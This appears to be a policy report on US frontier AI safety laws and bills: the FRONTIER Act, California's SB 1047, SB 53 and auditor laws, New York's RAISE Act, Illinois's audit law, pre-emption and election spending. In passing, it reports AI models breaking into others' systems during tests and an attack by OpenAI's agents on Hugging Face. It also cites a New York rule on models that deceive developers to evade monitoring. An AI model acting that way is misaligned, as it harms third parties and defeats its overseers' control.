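*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill provides for the officials who would run its scheme. The bill names the under secretary in its definitions and then assigns the post a long list of duties. The under secretary would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days and license an industry that hardly exists. Even if Commerce met that deadline and licensed a verifier as soon as its rules were ready, the largest developers would not have to hire one until about 18 months after the bill became law.

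Other critics want the government to do the testing. In an August letter, senators asked for mandatory tests. In the House, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called for mandatory government review of the most advanced models and said third-party audits alone were not enough. Speaking about audits in general, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems, but somebody also has to make the company fix them.

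The bill would also stop states from imposing new rules on frontier safety audits and incident reports. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the June draft drew substantial criticism for overriding state law.

By mid-September the bill had not had a hearing. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for one in November and thought a combined package might reach a floor vote in December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill not passed by then expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

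### Why companies ask for binding rules

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September and then endorsed the FRONTIER Act's plan for outside reviews, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. A company may support such a law because its leaders are worried about their own technology. They had some reason to worry by September, because several of their models had broken into other people's systems during tests. The proposals would also bind the companies making them. Anthropic's models would be among the first that Amodei's tests could block, and the bill's top tier is aimed at companies of OpenAI's size.

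A careful company also has a commercial reason to want a law that applies to its rivals, because waiting for a review shrinks its lead only if they don't wait too.

Companies might also want a law to restrain the government. The administration had pulled Anthropic's models from the market and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, both without a published standard. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, told the press that the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe only through an emergency order. The order would expire, and the secretary would have to justify it at a hearing. After Anthropic lost two products for most of the second half of June, other companies could find this protection worth the cost of a verifier.

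The bill's heaviest duties fall on the biggest companies, so it doesn't fit well with the suspicion that big companies want rules to burden small ones. Scott Franklin, one of its Republican sponsors, made that argument in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* describes an indirect way the bill could still burden smaller companies. If Commerce licenses only a few verifiers, established developers may take up all their time, and a growing company could struggle to hire one.

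Suppose Northlight reaches the top tier, which gives it 90 days to hire a verifier, but no verifier is free for nine months. At the maximum rate, it would owe about $180 million for the extra six months. That is under 2% of the $10 billion it must have spent to reach that tier, so the shortage would be expensive for Northlight but wouldn't force it out of the market. The bill requires yearly reports on the verifier market, which should at least reveal a shortage.

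Companies have a better chance of shaping the standards, because the accord lets them write their own and they would probably supply much of the expertise in an industry testing body. The regular meetings in the accord resemble the talks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already holding, so those talks may have influenced the text. But the accord left out the compulsory testing that Amodei wanted, and Trump's dislike of regulation explains this better than industry pressure does.

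OpenAI's endorsement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it came less than four months before the bill would expire. A company risks little by supporting a bill that may never pass. If the sponsors reintroduce it, the amendments OpenAI's lobbyists ask for will be more informative, particularly any to the thresholds or the verifier's access.

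## California's testing bill, its veto and its replacement

California's legislature passed a bill setting binding safety rules for frontier AI developers in August 2024, almost two years before the FRONTIER Act reached Congress, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a lighter law that relies mainly on disclosure, and in September 2026 he signed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one.

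### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The operations threshold matched the one in Biden's order, but the cost threshold made the bill narrower. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would update the operations threshold every year, while the cost threshold could change only with inflation.

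The bill was about "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on infrastructure, or actions by a model with little human oversight, that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage; and other harms of comparable severity.

A developer's duties depended on the stage it had reached:

- Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. It also had to write a safety protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, and publish a redacted version.
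- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially help to cause critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The same ban applied to using the model inside the company for anything beyond training and evaluation.
- Every year from 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor, publish a redacted audit report, and send the state attorney general a compliance statement signed by a senior executive.
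- After a safety incident, it had 72 hours to tell the attorney general.

The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so a company that published a model's weights did not have to shut down copies other people had downloaded.

Under the bill, the developer would have tested its own model and made the first judgement about whether the risk was unreasonable. No state official would have tested the model or approved its release. An auditor would have checked each year whether the developer had met the bill's requirements. These included taking reasonable care, so the auditor could have criticised a weak test, though perhaps only months after the release.

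The bill would have covered Heron, the invented model from earlier, if its training had cost $150 million. Suppose Northlight tests Heron for five days, finds nothing and releases it, and criminals then use it to shut down a hospital network. If Northlight had broken the bill's safety rules, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost, or $15 million, on top of damages. The limit for a later violation would have been 30%. In deciding whether Northlight had taken reasonable care, a court would have looked at the quality of its protocol and whether staff had followed it. It would also have compared the protocol with those of similar developers, so a five-day test would have looked bad if Northlight's rivals took a month.

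### What each side wanted

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment, weaken American leadership in AI and create arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it. OpenAI mainly argued that Congress should set the rules, not individual states. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would probably have applied to his company xAI.

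In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue a developer for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. The company said that applying its own safety policy to its first product launch had uncovered many ambiguities, and that state officials who had never built a frontier model could easily require the wrong precautions.

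Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but the state would not decide its contents. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. This would give companies room to improve their methods, but it relies on them fearing a lawsuit that would come only after many people had died. A company might also be unable to pay for a disaster on that scale, which would weaken the deterrent.

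### The August amendments

In mid-August the appropriations committee amended the bill. The table sets Anthropic's requests against the final text.

| Anthropic's request | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Count the quality of the safety protocol when judging "reasonable care" | Granted |
| Delete rules on uniform pricing for computing and AI models | Granted |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Granted |
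| Stop using deletion of a model's weights as a remedy | Granted: the final text does not mention deletion |
| Let developers publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with a new state division | Granted, with a copy to the attorney general |
| Abolish that new body, the Frontier Model Division | Partly: the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers, and a nine-member board had to approve the agency's rules |
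| Limit enforcement before harm occurs | Partly: penalties for unsafe conduct required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still seek a court order earlier |
| Cover a retrained model only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever was greater | Partly: $10 million, whatever the original cost, plus a compute threshold |
| Expect less precise and repeatable test procedures | Mostly refused: outsiders still had to be able to repeat the tests |
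| Delete identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | Refused |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers and leave out contractors | Refused |
| Remove the catch-all category of harm and exempt military operations | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Refused: 72 hours |

The bill's standard of care also became looser. Anthropic had complained that developers would have to test enough to give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe. The final text required "reasonable care" instead.

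This is better evidence of company influence than anything in the federal cases. Anthropic made detailed written requests about three weeks before the changes, and several of the changes match them closely. Wiener also confirmed the connection, saying that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Since he was also responding to others, some of these changes might have happened without Anthropic's letter.

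Whether the public lost from these changes is less clear. The state gave up much of its power to punish poor precautions, and that power could have been valuable. But the final bill kept the tests, the audit and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Dropping the pricing rules did not reduce safety, since they had little to do with catastrophes.

On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the company's version. Anthropic (2024) thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. The company still worried about early court orders and about how the agency's new binding rules for auditors would work in practice. Amodei noted that developers would have to undergo the audits but would not have to adopt the auditors' recommendations.

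The concessions did not satisfy some members of Congress. In a letter of 19 August on the site of the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), they acknowledged the improvements but told the Assembly's speaker that the bill still had substantial problems. The bill passed anyway, 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

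### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, he rejected the argument that there was no problem to solve. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, that California should leave national security risks to the federal government. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three reasons of his own. First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He was right about the gap. The bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $60 million to train, and the agency could not have fixed this by lowering the compute threshold, because the $100 million condition would still have applied. But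 this was a reason to widen the bill, and an odd reason to veto it, since the veto left the large models uncovered as well.

Newsom's second objection was that the bill ignored how a model was used. He said it took no account of whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or worked in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This would be a good objection to a law about biased hiring software, where the harm depends on the use, but it is weaker for weapons and hacking, because the person misusing the model chooses the use. If Heron can break into a hospital's network, it can do so whether Northlight sells it as a security tool or as a homework helper. The bill's tests also applied to each model rather than each function, so a company would not have had to repeat them for every simple task.

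Newsom's third reason was a lack of evidence. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do, and pointed to the work of the US AI Safety Institute. This was a fair concern in September 2024, because the institute had not yet published any test results. However, the bill already required the state's auditing rules to be consistent with the institute's guidance, and it provided for yearly updates. Amodei had warned in his letter that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years. About 20 months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its hacking ability, so the bill's supporters were not premature on that point.

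Company pressure probably contributed to Newsom's veto, but the published record doesn't show that he would have signed the bill without it. Most of the big developers had asked for the bill to fail. In his veto message, Newsom mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he repeated the worry about innovation that Andreessen Horowitz had raised. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him in much the same terms. But members of Congress from his own party had also objected to the bill, and two of his three reasons for the veto concerned its design more than its burden on industry.

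In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, all backers of the bill, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development and promised to keep working on legislation.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts how to regulate frontier AI, and they reported in 2025. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report. He also worked with the governor's office and appealed directly to the large developers, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, though Chris Lehane of OpenAI still argued for national rules over a patchwork of state ones. Anthropic endorsed it near the end of the session and was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to Axios'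 *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

The new law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), kept the 10²⁶ threshold but replaced the cost condition with a revenue condition. According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, the law's main duties fall on developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

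| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish a protocol that meets the bill's standard of reasonable care | Write, follow and publish a framework; the company largely decides its content |
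| Tests before release | Test for critical harm and keep repeatable records | Publish a report by the time of release, in which large developers summarise their risk assessments |
| Dangerous model | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No equivalent ban |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Not required |
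| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

SB 53 turned the requirements for testing and outside evaluation into disclosure requirements. A large developer must describe how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it found, but the law sets no minimum length for testing, so a five-day test is allowed if the developer reports it openly. SB 53 also dropped the ban on risky releases and the shutdown duty. The safety plan kept more of its force because a company must follow the framework it publishes. The state can punish a company for violating that framework, but not for publishing a weak one.

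SB 53 looks a lot like the first two parts of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It lacks the third part, liability for a catastrophe that a poor protocol helped to cause. Amodei had argued in his letter that this part was needed because, with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval.

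The audit requirement stayed in the bill longer than the other duties that were dropped. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2030. Legislators removed the requirement in early September, shortly before the final votes. The expert report probably didn't prompt the cut, because independent evaluation was one of its main recommendations. Developers had a motive to oppose the audits, which would have cost them money and given outsiders access to their records, but the timing doesn't show who asked for the cut.

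SB 53 also weakens Newsom's first objection to the earlier bill. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the biggest models, but SB 53, which he signed, uses the same compute threshold and places its heaviest duties only on the biggest companies. His position is easier to defend if he cared mostly about the burden on developers, since a poorly targeted requirement to publish does less damage than a poorly targeted requirement to test. Other states soon used SB 53 as a model for their own laws.

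### The auditor laws of 2026

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The two laws address independent evaluation, which SB 53 had left out. Bauer-Kahan said that industry could not be expected to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo an audit in order to develop or operate an AI system in California, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), so the CBS headline is wrong on its main point. McNerney's office calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

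SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. A verifier may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups on standards that include engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts. Verifiers must report to the legislature each year on their methods and funding, but they don't have to disclose what they found in any model.

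AB 1405's mandatory rules apply to auditors. From January 2029, anyone who carries out a "covered AI audit", which checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, must first join a public register. Under the rules set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't review their own work, and anyone who was responsible for the matter under audit at the company within the past year can't take part. The auditor gives its report to the company, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it, whereas SB 1047 would have required a redacted version to be published.

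Both bills lost provisions as they moved through the legislature. CalMatters' record of AB 1405 shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company can therefore write a lenient report and apply as soon as the audit ends.

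An early version of SB 813 offered developers more legal protection than the final law does. Under that version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. Someone injured by the model would have had to overcome that presumption to win. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence in such a case. This gives companies less reason to hire a verifier, but it also protects the public from developers that look for a lenient verifier and then use its certificate in court.

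The California Senate Rules Committee's January 2026 analysis, *SB 813* (2026), names Fathom, the nonprofit that also backs the FRONTIER Act, as the bill's source. At that stage the bill would have created a state AI safety commission. The legislature later dropped the commission and gave a smaller set of tasks to the existing agency. The sources don't give a reason, but cost may have been a factor. The agency had estimated that the register and complaints system alone in a 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

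OpenAI supported both laws. This was easier than supporting SB 1047 would have been, because neither law requires OpenAI to do anything, though it also called for binding national rules the same day. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws, objecting that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, but a developer working in several states could still face several sets of auditors.

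Verifiers' independence may be a harder problem. In summer 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR may have done excellent work, but it relied on the company it was investigating for both the credits and the model. SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether a verifier has any "operational" dependence on the company it assesses. A strict reading could rule out arrangements like this one, and small nonprofits might then struggle to pay for the work.

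A register of auditors makes more sense if the state expects to require audits later, because the auditors would already be in place. Newsom moved in that direction with Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September, nine days after signing the laws. The order brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and asked an expert group how to strengthen the state's rules, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The ideas under consideration include placing verifiers inside frontier companies and a government-verified "kill switch", which would go further than the shutdown capability in the bill he vetoed in 2024.

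## New York, Illinois and the campaign to override state laws

New York's legislature passed a frontier safety bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, just over three months before Newsom signed SB 53 in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite most of it to follow California's law. Illinois started from the same model in 2026 but added a yearly outside audit. The White House and much of the industry wanted federal rules to override state laws like these. Two rival political groups with AI money spent more than $110 million on the 2026 elections.

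### The RAISE Act before and after the rewrite

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the act. The version that passed in June, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembled the bill Newsom had vetoed. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, through weapons of mass destruction or crimes that a model committed largely on its own. "Deploying" included using the model inside the company for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. Developers would have tested their own models and kept records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

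In New York, a governor can sign a bill on condition that lawmakers pass a second bill with agreed changes. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms in December 2025 and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares it with the June text and with the bill that Gounardes introduced in March 2025.

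| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | In force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous model | No release if the risk is unreasonable | The same | No ban |
| Outside audit | Every year, with a redacted public report | None | None |
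| Records of tests | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat | The same | Public summaries of risk assessments |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | No special rule |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, but fewer events count |
| Maximum fine | 5% of spending on training compute, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
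| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provision | No provision |

If Northlight, the invented developer, had spent $1 billion training frontier models, its maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $50 million under the March text and $10 million under the June text. Under the final law, it would be $1 million.

The change from spending to revenue could matter more than the fines. Suppose Northlight has spent that $1 billion but earns only $200 million a year, because investors are paying for its research. The June text would have applied to it in full. The final law still requires Northlight to publish a short report with each new model and to report serious incidents, but not to have a safety plan. Even those two duties may be hard to enforce, because the civil penalties clause in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions only large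 developers.

The final law also narrowed what counts as an incident. Under the June text, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Under the final law, it must report a theft only if someone is killed or injured as a result. The final law does require a report in one case where nobody is hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe.

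Lawmakers won some concessions from Hochul. Her first proposal gave companies 15 days to report an incident, as California does, but the legislature restored the 72-hour limit, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The legislature also secured a new state office to administer the law. Fees on large developers will fund the office, which can write rules requiring more disclosure but has no power to test a model or stop a release.

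The audit requirement appears only in the March text on the New York State Senate's site and was gone before the June vote, so Hochul could not have removed it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) instead reports that New York passed the requirement and then quietly dropped it after months of negotiation with heavy industry influence. Companies may have pressed legislators to drop it that spring, but the published accounts don't name anyone who did.

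### What companies asked Hochul for

Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reports that by August 2025 the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a campaign for a veto of the bill. Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, also asked Hochul to veto it, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying money on bills like this one (Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025)). The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in the state.

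In December, Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with text almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The trade groups had asked for a veto. But the largest developers already had to obey SB 53 in California, so a copy of it would have added little to their obligations. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* cites one person who had seen the proposal as saying there was little difference between signing it and vetoing the bill.

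Lapowsky also reports that Hochul went further than New York's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had wanted. In talks with lawmakers, the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. Hochul would probably have kept that wording if she had simply been following the local industry's instructions.

Hochul may also have had reasons of her own. She changes roughly one in seven of the bills she receives, more than any previous governor, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025). Trump was also attacking differences in AI rules between states, and matching California's law was an obvious way to answer him.

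Both sides used money. In the week that Hochul's proposal leaked, a political committee called Leading the Future released an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress, and claiming that his act would create a "chaotic patchwork". One of Lapowsky's sources guessed, as a "gut reaction", that the committee had scared Hochul. San Francisco Public Press reports that Leading the Future also donated to Hochul's re-election campaign. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on government decisions.

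Industry pressure probably contributed to the rewrite, but the evidence is weaker than for California's amendments of August 2024. In California, Anthropic requested specific changes in a letter, and the legislature then made many of them. There is no published request for Hochul to substitute SB 53, although Bores said that some in the industry had been presenting that law as the most any state should do.

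### Why Illinois kept its audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to make developers hire an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

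The developer chooses the auditor, who must be independent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law has detailed rules on the auditor's competence, screening for conflicts of interest and publishing the report. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for staff to report dangers, and send their directors a summary of these disclosures every quarter.

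The auditor checks whether the company follows its own published safety plan. As with the White House accord, Northlight could promise a five-day hacking test, carry it out and pass the audit. A vague plan makes the audit even easier to pass. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes one company's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input", and no auditor could find a company in breach of that. But unlike the accord's audit, the Illinois audit is compulsory, and a company that doesn't run a test it promised now risks being found out.

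NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed the bill. They argued that an audit rule was premature because AI had no certified auditors, no agreed audit methods and no accepted safety standards. The NYU center considers this a weak argument because the auditing profession has until 2028 to develop, but eighteen months is not very long. California's SB 813 gave its own agency until January 2028 just to decide who counts as a competent verifier. Newsom has since brought some of the deadlines forward, but the first auditors in Illinois may still not have much guidance.

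Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, which is probably a large part of why the audit survived. When trade groups warned that audits were unworkable, legislators could reply that two of the companies that would be audited disagreed. Endorsing the bill also carried fairly little risk for the two companies, because both already published safety plans and an auditor who checks compliance can't order them to adopt a stricter one. SB 1047's audit would have been riskier for a developer, because it came with a legal standard of reasonable care and a ban on dangerous releases.

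The political mood had also changed. Illinois lawmakers voted in late May 2026, about seven weeks after Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its hacking ability. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to an NBC News count repeated in anintent's *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits* (2026). Those margins left opponents little hope of a veto, and Pritzker had already said he would sign. Hochul had faced her decision six months earlier, when no state required audits and the president had just threatened states that regulated AI.

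Illinois lawmakers estimate that their state, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer is unlikely to give up that many customers to avoid an audit, so a company that wants to escape state rules has more to gain from a federal law that overrides them.

### The attempts at pre-emption

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. In 2025, supporters of pre-emption put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

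Trump then tried to discourage state laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The order relies on lawsuits and lost funding rather than cancelling laws directly, so a state can keep its law if it is willing to risk both.

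Pressure from Washington has worked at least once without a lawsuit. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

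Colorado is a less clear case. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI Act of 2024, and in May 2026 the state replaced it before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have led the state to replace the law, but the decision could also have had local causes.

In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Other proposals for federal AI rules were already circulating in Congress when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. Its central bargain was a three-year freeze on state laws, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), in return for twice-yearly audits of the largest developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes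 State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that technology companies would use such a freeze to have state laws struck down in court.

The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the draft in July, limited the override to state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Those are the main subjects of the Illinois and New York laws, so the narrower wording would not have helped other states that wanted to copy them. But the bill offered more testing than any state requires, because licensed verifiers would judge whether the biggest developers' safeguards were good enough.

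On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan released an outline that turned the override into a "floor", meaning that federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. Lau and colleagues note that the new version would also add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, and that Obernolte had not signed on. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and the current Congress ends on 3 January.

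If federal law sets a floor, someone has to decide whether a state's law is stronger. Suppose Northlight earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years. Illinois would require an audit, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act would not, because its audit requirement starts at $1 billion of spending. For OpenAI, the federal bill is plainly stricter. A court could therefore find the Illinois audit rule stronger than the federal one for some companies and weaker for others.

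CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said in December that the industry cares about a "harmonized national approach", not pre-emption for its own sake (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal floor would not create one, because any state could still set stricter rules. CCIA had already asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

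### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to federal candidates. It favours a single national framework for AI. Its main opponent was Public First, which wants stricter regulation.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife; Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
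| Money raised | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million |
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending and win totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which took Public First's numbers from the group itself and counted two of Leading the Future's races before they were decided. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that about half of Public First's $80 million came from Anthropic.

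Federal filings show only part of the money. Leading the Future's main committee reported raising $50.3 million directly, and the $125 million is the network's own figure, according to HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. The network has separate committees for Democrats and Republicans, and a nonprofit that can pay for issue advertisements without naming its donors. The Brockmans gave $25 million between them, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. In September 2026 Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million.

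Brockman was funding a campaign against separate state rules while his company, OpenAI, was endorsing the Illinois audit. The money was his and his wife's, and OpenAI may have supported the Illinois law as a model for a national one, but legislators would have had mixed signals about what the company wanted.

The two networks spent mostly on primaries, where turnout is lower and advertising can do more to make a candidate known. The Intercept's analysis of filings, cited by HR NEWS, found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries by late October and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of the primary money, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Early on, it spent more than $1 million helping Melissa Bean win a Democratic House primary in Illinois, and $1.4 million on four Texas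 Republicans who all won or reached a runoff (Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*).

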